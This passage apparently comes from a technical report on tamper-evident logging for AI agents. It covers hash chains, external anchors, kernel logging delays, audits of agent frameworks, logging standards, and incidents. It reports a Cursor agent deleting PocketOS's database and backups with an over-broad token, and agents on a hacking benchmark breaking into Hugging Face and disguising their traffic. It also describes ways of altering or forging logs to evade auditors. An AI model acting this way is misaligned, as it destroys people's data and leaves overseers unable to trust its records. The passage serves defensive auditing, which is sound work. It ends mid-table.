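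The system was tested on a simulated bank with 4 million accounts. The protection added about 9% to the running time when each transaction updated four balances, and about 11% with 2 to 64 updates per transaction. The increase was greatest, at 16%, for rows of 10 bytes and insignificant for the largest rows, of 1000 bytes. The number of hash operations mattered more than the amount of data, so an agent's log with long tool outputs should be slowed less than one with many tiny entries.

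The notary in these tests was the researchers' own program, which normally answered after two seconds. They contacted it every five seconds, far more often than they recommended for real use. Increasing its response time from one second to four left the total time at about 98 seconds, because the database kept working while it waited for a reply. Database speed is therefore no reason to put off contacting the notary until midnight, but fees might be if the notary charges per request, since contacting it every five seconds means 17,280 requests a day.

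Verification took less than 1% of the time it took to create the log, even though the verifier has to read all of it. These figures come from tests on a Pentium 4 using the SHA-1 hash function, for which cryptographers have since found collisions. A modern system would need a different hash function and new measurements.

### Finding out when and where somebody tampered

The original check shows only whether somebody has tampered with the log. *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering* (2008) adds further validation steps whose combined results narrow down when the tampering took place and which data it affected.

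Extra checks help narrow down when a log was changed. Suppose an outsider receives the head hash of a chained invoice log every midnight and verifies the log every Sunday. On Thursday 19 March, the administrator changes a row from Tuesday 3 March and recomputes the chain. The check on 15 March passes and the one on 22 March fails, so the change happened between those two Sundays.

To find the altered row, the outsider compares the recomputed chain with the original hash for each midnight. The hash for Monday 2 March matches and the one for Tuesday does not, so the earliest altered row dates from Tuesday. Every later hash will also differ, because it depends on Tuesday's rows. To find out whether the administrator also changed Wednesday's rows, the outsider restarts the calculation from Tuesday's original hash and checks whether Wednesday's rows produce Wednesday's original hash.

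More frequent anchors would narrow the search for the altered row, and more frequent checks would narrow the period in which the change could have occurred. Neither would identify the person responsible, and *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering* does not address that question.

### Where Microsoft's ledger sends its hashes

Microsoft's technical paper *SQL ledger* (2021) describes a commercial product with a similar design, the ledger feature of Azure SQL Database. The database periodically produces a digest, the hash of its latest block. Microsoft lists three places to store digests: Azure's cloud storage with a retention lock, Azure Confidential Ledger (a separate Microsoft service for tamper-evident records), and write-once devices on the customer's premises.

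As with other anchors, these places protect against different people. The device on the premises can stop a database administrator who has no access to the server room, but not the company. The cloud services don't help someone who suspects Microsoft, because Microsoft runs both the database and the storage for its digests.

The 9% to 16% slowdown that Snodgrass and colleagues measured cannot be used as an estimate for this product, because the database and the hashing are both different. Customers have to measure the slowdown on their own workloads.

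### The delay before an entry is safe

Even an anchor every five seconds leaves ample time for a fast program to alter an entry. Research on operating-system logs has measured much shorter delays. These logs record system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. For an agent that runs commands, they can therefore provide a second record, written by the operating system.

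When a program makes a system call, the kernel (the core of the operating system) queues a log entry in memory, and a separate logging program stores it later. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, found that this takes 25 to 250 milliseconds. An intruder who gains root access (full control of the machine) during that delay can remove entries about the break-in from the queue. The secure log never receives them, so it still passes verification. Designers of secure logs had assumed that each event was protected the moment it happened. Hoang, Wu and Yuan, in *Faster Yet Safer*, conclude that the attack defeats every secure logging system except KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella and colleagues designed in response.

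In KennyLoggings, the kernel adds a keyed tag to each log entry before queuing it and changes the key each time, as in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. An intruder can still delete the entry, but a verifier will notice it is missing. Adding the tag takes 340 nanoseconds. *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports an overhead of 8% to 11% for programs that produce many log entries.

The alternative is to get entries out of the intruder's reach sooner. Storing each one separately would be slow, because storage devices handle small messages inefficiently. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) reports tests in which data moved up to 78 times faster in one-megabyte blocks than in 512-byte blocks. Existing systems therefore sent entries in batches, often after tens of seconds.

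HardLog sends log entries to a separate device, a single-board computer in the prototype. Before the operating system starts a program or changes a permission, it waits until the device has stored every earlier entry. More frequent events, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, and their entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed a range of ordinary programs, including the Firefox browser and several databases, by an average of 6.3%.

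An agent's harness could likewise wait for an outside receipt before each payment, as in Haber and Stornetta's stricter arrangement, but let the agent read invoices without waiting.

Whether 15 milliseconds is short enough depends on how quickly an intruder can shut down the logger. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, examined 15 recent methods of gaining root access to a Linux machine. The three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from the start of the attack to shutting down the logger. Auditd, the standard Linux logger, left entries exposed for one to ten seconds on a busy machine.

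A newer logger, eAudit, had a much shorter delay on a busy machine, around 100 milliseconds. On an idle machine, the average was close to 10 seconds and some delays approached 100 seconds. Mishra and Sekar discovered this by accident when a test script failed to start its workload. Each processor core kept recent entries in its own cache, which only that core could empty, so an idle core could hold entries for a long time. A machine that runs an agent may also be idle while a model elsewhere generates the agent's next step, so a test under full load can understate the risk.

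Their own system, WinSeal, lets active cores empty the caches of idle ones and sends the entries to a remote server. It reduced the typical delay to between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds, with a maximum below 10, so the fastest of the three attacks could still occasionally succeed. WinSeal added 9.5% to running times, or 15% with tags that reveal deleted entries. The tags matter most when the network fails, because entries then accumulate on the machine and the delay grows.

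### Why the reported overheads are hard to compare

Mishra and Sekar also retested KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, a later system. The original papers reported overheads of around 10%, and the retest gave similar results with the same light workloads. With heavier workloads, programs ran 6 to 10 times slower on one core and about 30 times slower on eight. One original test had produced about 4000 log events a second, while the heaviest workload in the retest was meant to produce about 300,000 per core. The 10% figure is therefore useful only alongside the event rate.

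The older systems needed old versions of Linux, so Mishra and Sekar ran them in virtual machines, which could have slowed them slightly. A more important cause of their slowness was that both compute their tags one after another, so additional cores produce more events but do not help tag them.

A logger that cannot keep up may also lose entries. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues found that other systems lost 31% to 98% of entries in tests where their own system, Nitro, lost almost none. Nitro gives each core its own key and tag so that cores don't wait for one another. It performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in tests based on real programs. Zhao and colleagues measured the logger's processor time, whereas Mishra and Sekar measured how long the programs took to finish, so their overheads are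 not directly comparable.

For an auditor, a lost entry is as serious as an omitted one. The high losses occurred in tests designed to overload the logger. An agent that makes a few tool calls a minute will not produce that load by itself, but the commands it runs might, because compiling a large program can generate a very large number of system calls.

All these systems protect against an intruder who gains control after logging has begun. Ahmad and colleagues assume the machine was honestly configured, and Mishra and Sekar assume no attacker has root access until a few seconds after logging starts. But an administrator has root access from the first day, and HardLog lets authorised administrators delete old entries remotely. The short delays are therefore relevant to the risk from an outside intruder, or from an agent that gains root access during its work, but not from an administrator.

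### What recording an agent's actions costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* provides measurements for the logs of agents themselves. Its developers compared five configurations, each of which added one layer to the last:

- "Baseline" writes plain text records.
- "Schema" records each event in a fixed set of fields, such as the proposed action, any human approval and the result, in a compact binary format.
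- "Chain" adds a SHA-256 hash chain.
- "Merkle" builds a Merkle tree over every 100 events.
- "Full" prepares and signs a blockchain transaction with the resulting hash.

The events came from a program that imitates an agent's tool calls. The developers ran each configuration 30 times on a single Apple computer, recording 10,000 events per run.

| Configuration | Median time per event (microseconds) | 99% of events took less than (milliseconds) | Bytes per event |
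|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.3 | 0.03 | 272 |
| Schema | 6.0 | 0.01 | 476 |
| Chain | 48.2 | 0.08 | 477 |
| Merkle | 48.8 | 4.1 | 512 |
| Full | 47.6 | 30.0 | 512 |

The full system's median time is 27.3 microseconds higher than plain logging's. The paper's abstract gives the added time as about 48 microseconds, but that is the total time. Either figure is negligible beside a half-second tool call.

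The binary format was faster than plain text, which hides some of the time that hashing adds. The median rises by 42.2 microseconds from "Schema" to "Chain". The schema, which records more about each event, accounts for 204 of the 240 extra bytes of storage. The chain adds only one byte, probably because the schema already reserves room for the hash.

The median also does not reflect the extra work at every hundredth event, when the system builds a tree and signs a transaction. This work takes about 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the transaction over the network. A production system could do it in the background, but the tests did not include such a system.

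To check the results on real data, the developers replayed five recordings of SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a median of 2.4 microseconds. The recordings contained only 38 events, none of them an approval or a delegation to another agent, so they confirm that the overhead is small but provide little evidence about a busy company's agents.

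### What the anchors cost

The developers sent 100 anchors to a test version of Base, a secondary blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum. An anchor used 91,800 units of "gas" on average, the unit in which these networks charge for computation. They assumed a price of 30 billionths of an ether per unit on Ethereum itself and 2500 dollars per ether, so one anchor would cost

$$91{,}800 \times 30 \times 10^{-9} \times 2500 \approx 6.89 \text{ dollars}$$

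For the secondary chain, they assumed a gas price 3000 times lower than Ethereum's, so each anchor costs about 0.23 cents. With 100 events per anchor, 100,000 events need 1000 anchors, which cost 6885 dollars on Ethereum or 2.30 dollars on the secondary chain. The gas use was measured, but the difference between the two totals comes entirely from the assumed prices.

At one event a second, 100 events take 100 seconds, which the paper treats as the exposure window, leaving out the time until the blockchain accepts the anchor. The cost depends on the number of anchors and not on how many events each one covers:

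| Events per anchor | Window at one event a second | Secondary chain (dollars per 100,000 events) | Ethereum (dollars per 100,000 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 22.95 | 68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 2.30 | 6885 |
| 1000 | About 17 minutes | 0.23 | 689 |

An agent that records one event a second for a year would need 315,360 anchors of 100 events each. At the assumed prices, this would cost about $720 on the secondary chain and $2.2 million on Ethereum. A single daily anchor on Ethereum would cost about $2,500 a year, but it would leave some events exposed for a whole day.

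Agents act at uneven rates. If an agent makes one tool call a minute, it needs 100 minutes to fill a batch of 100, and the first call remains exposed throughout. An operator can limit this exposure by sending an anchor after 100 events or two minutes, whichever comes first. In the worst case, an agent that acts slowly but steadily would then need 720 anchors a day, costing about 1.65 dollars on the secondary chain.

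### How to read the detection rates

The developers then tampered with a log of 10,000 events in four ways. For each attack, they chose ten positions (eight spread through the log and two at its end) and ran the verifier.

| Attack | Baseline and Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
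| Create a forked log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% detection rate reflects which positions the developers chose to test, not the share of dishonest administrators a hash chain would catch. The chain missed only changes to the log's last event, which no later hash covers. If the developers had tried all 10,000 positions, the chain would have caught 99.99% of the edits.

The edits also left all the stored hashes unchanged. Neither the chain nor the Merkle tree would have caught a full rewrite like the one in the invoice log, at any position.

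The fourth attack most closely resembles a full rewrite by an insider. The developers recorded one log, then used a separate recorder to create a second log with the same beginning but a different continuation. Only the full configuration detected this split view, because the forked log's hashes differed from the anchored ones at all ten positions.

The collision argument guarantees this result, so the ten trials mainly show that the program has no obvious bugs. The original log was already anchored in each trial, so the tests do not cover an insider who rewrites events during the exposure window or a harness that records false events.

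The tests did not include a timestamp authority, but one should also have exposed the fork. The results therefore support anchoring in general and give no reason to prefer a blockchain.

In another test, the developers planted a malicious instruction in a simulated agent's documents and searched for the safety check that followed. A text search of the baseline log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned only the correct one. This advantage came from the schema and did not depend on hashing. The developers wrote both the simulated failures and the searches, and they acknowledge that the result partly reflects the search method.

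### Whether anyone runs the verification

In these experiments, the researchers ran the verifier themselves. A company might never run it, and tampering would then go unnoticed however accurate the verifier is. In *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, a post on Microsoft's Azure SQL blog, Vanhove (2026) writes that many customers set up ledger tables but skip the verification procedure. He gives no numbers, but a supplier has little reason to invent this complaint about its customers.

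A company that checks one log in five at random will detect at most one tampered log in five, even if the check always detects tampering, and none if the insider knows in advance which logs it will skip. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to checking more logs, since verification took little of it in the tests by Snodgrass and colleagues. Somebody also has to schedule the check, keep access to the outside hashes and investigate failures.

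Who runs the check also matters. Vanhove's sample script reads the digest locations from the database, then has the same database verify itself against those digests. This is convenient for an honest administrator, but an auditor who suspects the administrator should bring her own list of digest locations and verify a copy of the database on another machine. Snodgrass and colleagues likewise assume an independent verifier that works on a copy.

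Ahmad and colleagues point out that an ordinary crash can destroy the latest entries or tags before the system stores them, and that verification then fails as it would after an attack. Suppose somebody tampers with one log in 1000, and crashes cause one untouched log in 100 to fail. Among 100,000 logs, there would be 100 failures from tampering and 999 from crashes, so only about 9% of the alarms would be genuine. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports no false alarms, but the four attacks it tested did not include a crash halfway through a write.

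Some designs limit the damage from such accidents. In WinSeal, each entry's key depends on its sequence number, so a verifier can still check the entries after a missing one. The verifier cannot tell from the gap alone whether a crash or an attack caused it, so an investigator would have to look for traces of a crash elsewhere, such as a restart recorded by another machine.

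## Surveys and tests of the records AI agents leave

Most of the speed tests used research prototypes designed to make logs tamper-evident. Dai and colleagues instead examined the records that existing agent software writes. They surveyed the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, then ran five of them to test whether someone who was not present could tell a true record from a false one.

### What sixteen frameworks keep

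A framework is ready-made software for running agents, and it includes the harness. Thirteen of the sixteen come from an earlier catalogue of coding agents, which write and repair software, and Dai and colleagues added the other three. The list includes OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, aider, cline and SWE-agent. It leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues searched sixteen frameworks for a record that an outsider can check against something the running software did not write, such as a second writer's log or an external anchor. None keeps one. Only three (cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness) keep an append-only log, and in each case the framework itself is the only writer. Deepseek-harness also computes a checksum, a value for detecting changes, over its own log, but an insider who controls the software can recompute it.

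Frameworks may also save each session's history, for instance so that a user can resume work. These histories are weak evidence too, because fourteen of the sixteen frameworks either keep no durable session record or rewrite or delete it in normal operation.

Language models made these judgements. Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework's code three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict, and the majority verdict was used. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, repeated the work and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. It also found no framework with a record that outsiders can check. Human judges later checked only the verdict on which the models disagreed, for aider, and agreed with Claude.

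The main risk in a negative verdict is that the model overlooked something, so another model reread the code behind each one and named files where a missed feature might be. New readings of those files raised one framework to the middle category, a log that only the framework writes, and none to the top category. Dai and colleagues also surveyed other properties of the frameworks, but they dropped their claims about those properties because human judges agreed with the model on only 26 of 33 verdicts, one too few to reach the 80% they had required in advance.

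The survey of source code shows what protection a company gets if it adds nothing to the software. It cannot show how companies use the software in practice. An operator can upload aider's log to a locked bucket every hour, or send the log's hash to a timestamp authority, without any built-in support in aider.

### False entries and missing requests

Dai and colleagues next tested whether a hash chain would improve such a record. They added one to aider's log and altered aider so that it wrote false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the language model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model never produced, such as a closing report that all tests had passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

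This result for the missing replies is expected, given the proof that sealing a log cannot show that it is complete. The high detection rates in *Agent Flight Recorder* are only for edits made after recording.

SWE-agent's records had gaps even when nobody interfered with them. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In one set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records lacked tool calls for these reasons.

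SWE-agent never carried out the missing calls, so the gaps hide only attempts, but an investigator may still need to know about those. Suppose the invoice agent asked for payments to three accounts in one reply, the harness refused, and the agent then asked for one. A log with the same flaw would show a single, ordinary payment request.

Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. Nothing in those records distinguishes them from the rest.

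### Whether readers notice an altered record

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor who has only the harness's record could spot tampering by reading it carefully. They gave five harnesses fourteen programming tasks, twice each, for 140 runs of at most seven minutes. Eight tasks recreate faults from real production incidents, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs.

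A script then made one change to a copy of each of 115 of the resulting records. It removed an entry, changed one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or added an invented one. To keep the script from leaving obvious traces, Dai and colleagues showed Claude the original and the altered copy side by side and repaired the script until Claude had trouble telling them apart. Claude picked out the altered copy 84% of the time at first and 57.5% after five rounds of repairs, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek still picked it out 61% of the time, so some traces probably remained.

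In the main test, each reader saw one copy at a time and had to say whether someone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged about two in five clean records. If 10 records in 1,000 were altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them and 52 clean records at these rates, so roughly 9% of its flags would be correct. Gemini would flag about 9 altered records and 413 clean ones, so only 2% of its flags would be correct.

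The test was somewhat unfair to Gemini. The researchers had shortened some records by replacing repeated text with placeholders, which Gemini often flagged as signs of tampering. The researchers estimate that this raised its false alarm rate by about ten percentage points, so the rate would have been above 30% even without the placeholders.

Readers were worst at noticing omissions. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude directly whether aider's records from the earlier test were faithful, it called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged all 14 records with an invented sentence, but when it was asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

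The records were still useful for finding faults in the software. With the harness's record, the three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. A company that keeps logs for debugging may therefore be satisfied with a record that would be weak evidence in a dispute.

The models also overestimated how well the record supported their answers. Each model had to quote the passages it relied on and mark those that rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude marked 87% of its passages this way, Gemini 96% and DeepSeek 94%. A fixed rule based on who wrote each passage gave 69%, 41% and 48%. Even this rule was lenient, because it counted tool output as support although the harness itself had filed that output. A model's own rating of its evidence is therefore not a reliable guide for an auditor who uses the model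 to read agent logs.

### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

As an alternative to a careful reader, Dai and colleagues offer a second log of model traffic, programs and file changes, which they call a ledger. Its rows form a hash chain, and a public timestamp service dates the latest row, so the design combines a second writer with an external anchor.

A script compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions to find omissions, inventions and changes. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines that splits the file into entries, and a short list of exemptions for text that the harness itself legitimately writes, such as an error message.

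The most convincing test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 changed entries and 29 of 30 omissions. It found no invented or changed entries in the 84 clean records.

The search for omissions did report 15 of those clean records, but these were not false alarms, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. The check for inventions and changes raised no false alarms, yet it was strict enough to catch mismatches. When the researchers compared 199 clean records from this test and another with the ledgers of the wrong runs, it flagged every one. Still, zero false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%.

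Another test used 115 altered records in five formats, from runs with DeepSeek's model. The comparison exposed 109 of them: 38 of 43 inventions, all 28 changed entries and 43 of 44 omissions. It also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand. With further exemptions, which they wrote after seeing those records, it flagged only one. A company that applies the method to a new log format should therefore expect false alarms until it finds the exemptions it needs.

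Two tests concern the weaknesses of such a ledger. In one, the harness falsely reported to both the model and the record that failed tests had passed, and the exit codes in the ledger exposed all 11 false results. In the other, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For a regulator who distrusts the operator, these copies are the most valuable evidence in the study, provided the regulator gets them directly from the provider.

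Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that the comparison would miss. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. After the researchers required one-to-one matching, it failed in all 50 attempts, but the stricter check also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline.

These detection rates may not carry over to a company's own systems. The paper is a preprint, and its authors controlled the sandbox, wrote the script that altered the records and acted as the honest operator the design requires. Most of the altered records contained a single change, and every run was a short programming task.

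In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the sandbox also blocked all outside connections except those to the model, so the agents could not connect to a bank or a mail server. With a bank connection, a model could request a payment of 950 euros, and the harness could send 9500 but report 950 to the model and in the log. The ledger and the log would then both show the wrong amount unless the payment left some trace in a program's exit code or a file.

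### Which requirements are law and which are drafts

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events". According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The invoice agent would probably fall outside both groups, but an agent that screens job applicants would fall within the first.

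Articles 19 and 26 require companies that provide or use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

Two technical standards are meant to help companies follow Article 12. The first, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard on AI system logging. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is the draft sent out for a vote in November 2025. The standard had reached the final draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a German project page, lists the European version as a final draft.

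The second, EN 18229-1, is a European standard still under public comment. The German engineering association VDE says it refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is intended to be harmonised under the AI Act. If the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that products that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements, though companies can still comply in another way.

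The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, also has drafts on agent logs. One of its working groups adopted a proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and replaced it with a working-group draft in September 2026. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format specifically for agents. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit and which carries no IETF endorsement. Neither draft creates a legal duty.

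| Document | Status | Protection for the log | External anchor or second writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with logging duties from December 2027 | Retention for at least six months | Requires neither |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft of a voluntary standard | Secure storage and access controls | Public summary mentions neither |
| IETF working-group draft | Draft | Tamper-evident audit records | Tamper-evidence requirement specifies neither |
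| *Agent Audit Trail* | Individual draft | Hash chain | Recommends both for some systems |

Article 12 does not name a method for making logs tamper-evident. A database table in which an administrator can edit every row could satisfy it, as long as the system records the right events. Deleting a row too early could breach the retention rule, but the Act does not require measures that would expose the deletion. The US rule for broker-dealers goes further by requiring either write-once storage or a complete history of changes.

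The public summary of ISO/IEC 24970 describes requirements for secure storage and for third-party access. The standard defines a logging component as either part of an AI system or something linked to it. A separate recorder would fit this definition, but so would the harness.

The working-group draft is stricter in one respect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* quotes it as saying that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". This requirement applies only to software that claims to follow the draft, and it doesn't specify whose tampering must be detectable. A developer might consider a hash chain that the software computes itself sufficient, although 28 false records passed verification in aider's chain.

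Of these documents, Sharif's draft comes closest to the measures that the tests support. It requires a SHA-256 hash chain and makes signatures optional. It also sorts agents into five trust levels, according to how reliably they can prove their identity. For the top three levels, a component independent of the agent should write the records, while agents at the lowest two levels may write their own. For the top two levels, the draft recommends external timestamps. In IETF drafts, both "should" and "recommended" allow exceptions for good reasons, so a company could follow the format without independent recording or external timestamps.

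Sharif's first version, from March 2026, had no rules on who writes the log or when. The August version requires high-risk systems to write a record before any action that moves money, and says they should write a second one afterwards. This would resemble Haber and Stornetta's stricter arrangement if the harness also sent the first record's hash to an outsider before paying, but the draft does not require that.

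The draft also keeps raw inputs and outputs out of the log to protect privacy. The invoice agent's record would therefore contain a hash of the payment's arguments instead of the amount or the account number. An auditor would have to get the original arguments from another system, and if the company had deleted them, she could not read what the agent paid.

Sharif's draft is partly out of date on the AI Act. It gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duties, and it says Article 12 requires logs to follow recognised standards, a requirement that is not in the adopted text.

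A third IETF proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), describes how to connect records of what agents do for users and for one another. Its May 2026 version lists "transparency receipts" among the items an audit should produce. A receipt normally proves that a transparency log has included a record, so it could serve as an external anchor if somebody other than the agent's operator runs the log. This proposal is also only a draft, and it is meant to inform developers, not to set a binding standard.

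## Incidents and court cases in which records could be altered or lost

Neither the EU AI Act nor the drafts for agent logs require a company to keep its log out of its own administrators' reach. Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at a New York maker of wireless products, had administrative access to the company's accounts at AWS and at GitHub, a service that stores source code. In December 2020 he used that access to download gigabytes of confidential data.

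### A thief on the response team

Sharp altered log retention policies and other files to conceal his activity, according to the press release *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. He also renamed session files to make coworkers appear responsible. The indictment alleged that he cut the retention period for certain logs to one day.

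The company then put him on the team that dealt with the theft. While on that team, he sent an anonymous ransom note demanding 50 bitcoin, about 1.9 million dollars at the time. He pleaded guilty in February 2023 and received six years in prison that May.

According to a news report reposted on Vulners, a security website, law enforcement traced a connection to an account with Surfshark, a service that hides its users' internet addresses. Sharp had bought the account through PayPal. He had administrative access to his employer's systems but not to PayPal's records.

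A retention lock in compliance mode, but not in governance mode, would have preserved the log files already stored, whatever deletion rule the insider set. It would not have stopped him from switching off logging or choosing a shorter retention period for new files. Signed hourly digests stored outside the company would have shown only that log files were missing.

The false names are harder to guard against. If Sharp renamed the sessions after the log had recorded them, an external anchor would have exposed the change. If he entered a coworker's name when he opened a session, both a lock and an anchor would have preserved the false name. A log is therefore safer if it takes the user's identity from the credential rather than from a label the user chooses. The same applies to agents that share one account and name themselves.

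Sharp was also on the response team, so if the company had asked him to verify the logs, he could have reported whatever result suited him.

### Branch accounts that the supplier could change

Sharp was one employee acting against his company. In the Post Office cases, the people who could alter the record worked for the system's supplier, and the record served as evidence against somebody else.

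The British state-owned Post Office introduced the accounting system Horizon in its branches in 2000 and moved to an online version in 2010. Fujitsu supplied and supported the system. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office commonly demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters. A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office.

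In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court of Justice case *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) that bugs in Horizon could cause discrepancies in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu had been able to insert, edit and delete transaction data there without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could do this.

A daily anchor would have helped detect some of these changes. If Horizon had printed a slip each evening with the branch's head hash and number of entries, the subpostmaster could have kept it. The account would no longer have matched the slip if Fujitsu had later edited or deleted a transaction from that day.

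Inserting a new transaction overnight adds to the log without changing any earlier entry, so the old hash still matches the first part of the account and a consistency proof between the two evenings succeeds. To detect the insertion, the subpostmaster would need the number of entries. If the branch closed with 412 entries and opened with 413, a person or program had added one while it was closed. An insertion during opening hours would be one entry among hundreds, and only a reliable record of who made each entry would distinguish it from the others.

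Write-once storage and published hashes would not have corrected Horizon's bugs. Fujitsu archived transaction messages with checksums, and its employees told courts that they had checked the retrieved records and found them intact. A record could pass those checks even if Horizon had written the wrong amount or someone other than the subpostmaster had made the entry.

To dispute an amount, a subpostmaster needed a record from another source, such as a customer's bank or a paper receipt. English courts at the time presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

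The public inquiry, chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. The volume mainly covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Sir Wyn also concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

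### PocketOS and the account that held everything

An AI agent can destroy records without meaning to hide anything. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and payments.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the PocketOS founder's account of the incident. The Cursor agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential did not work. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. The deletion took about nine seconds.

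Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately.

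The request that deleted PocketOS's production data also deleted its backups, founder Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of reservations. But Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data within about 30 minutes of its chief executive learning of the problem.

The company could not have counted on this recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab adds that the PocketOS deletion made the company's backups look unavailable on Railway's website, although the data still existed. An insider could similarly hide an archived record by removing its index entry while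 leaving the record itself intact.

If PocketOS had kept the agent's log in the same volume as the database, the request would have deleted both. A second volume in the same account would have survived this request, but the token would have let the agent delete that volume too. An agent's log therefore needs to be in an account that the agent's other credentials cannot reach, and written with a credential that can only add entries. A compliance-mode lock would also block a deletion request, which a published hash cannot do.

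A separate account at the same provider still depends on that provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how, in 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian pension fund that managed 124 billion dollars. The fund's data was replicated across regions, but the deletion affected every replica, and the data survived only in a backup with another company. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took its systems offline, after which the article was republished. An important log should have a copy at a second company, and a published hash lets anyone check that the copies agree.

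Crane also published an explanation in which the agent wrote that it had guessed. The model produced this explanation after the deletion, in reply to a question, so it is not a record of how the agent made its decision. Railway's confirmation that it received an authenticated deletion request is better evidence of what happened, since neither the agent nor PocketOS wrote it.

### Four sets of records from one attack

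In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No single party had a full record of the attack, and investigators pieced together what happened from four main sets of records.

| Record | Who held it | Who might have changed it | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in an outside sandbox that the agents had taken over | A third party, until Hugging Face retrieved them | The agents, which had full control of the sandbox | Hugging Face retrieved only part |
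| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | Its staff, and possibly agents with administrator rights | Agents had disguised much of their traffic |
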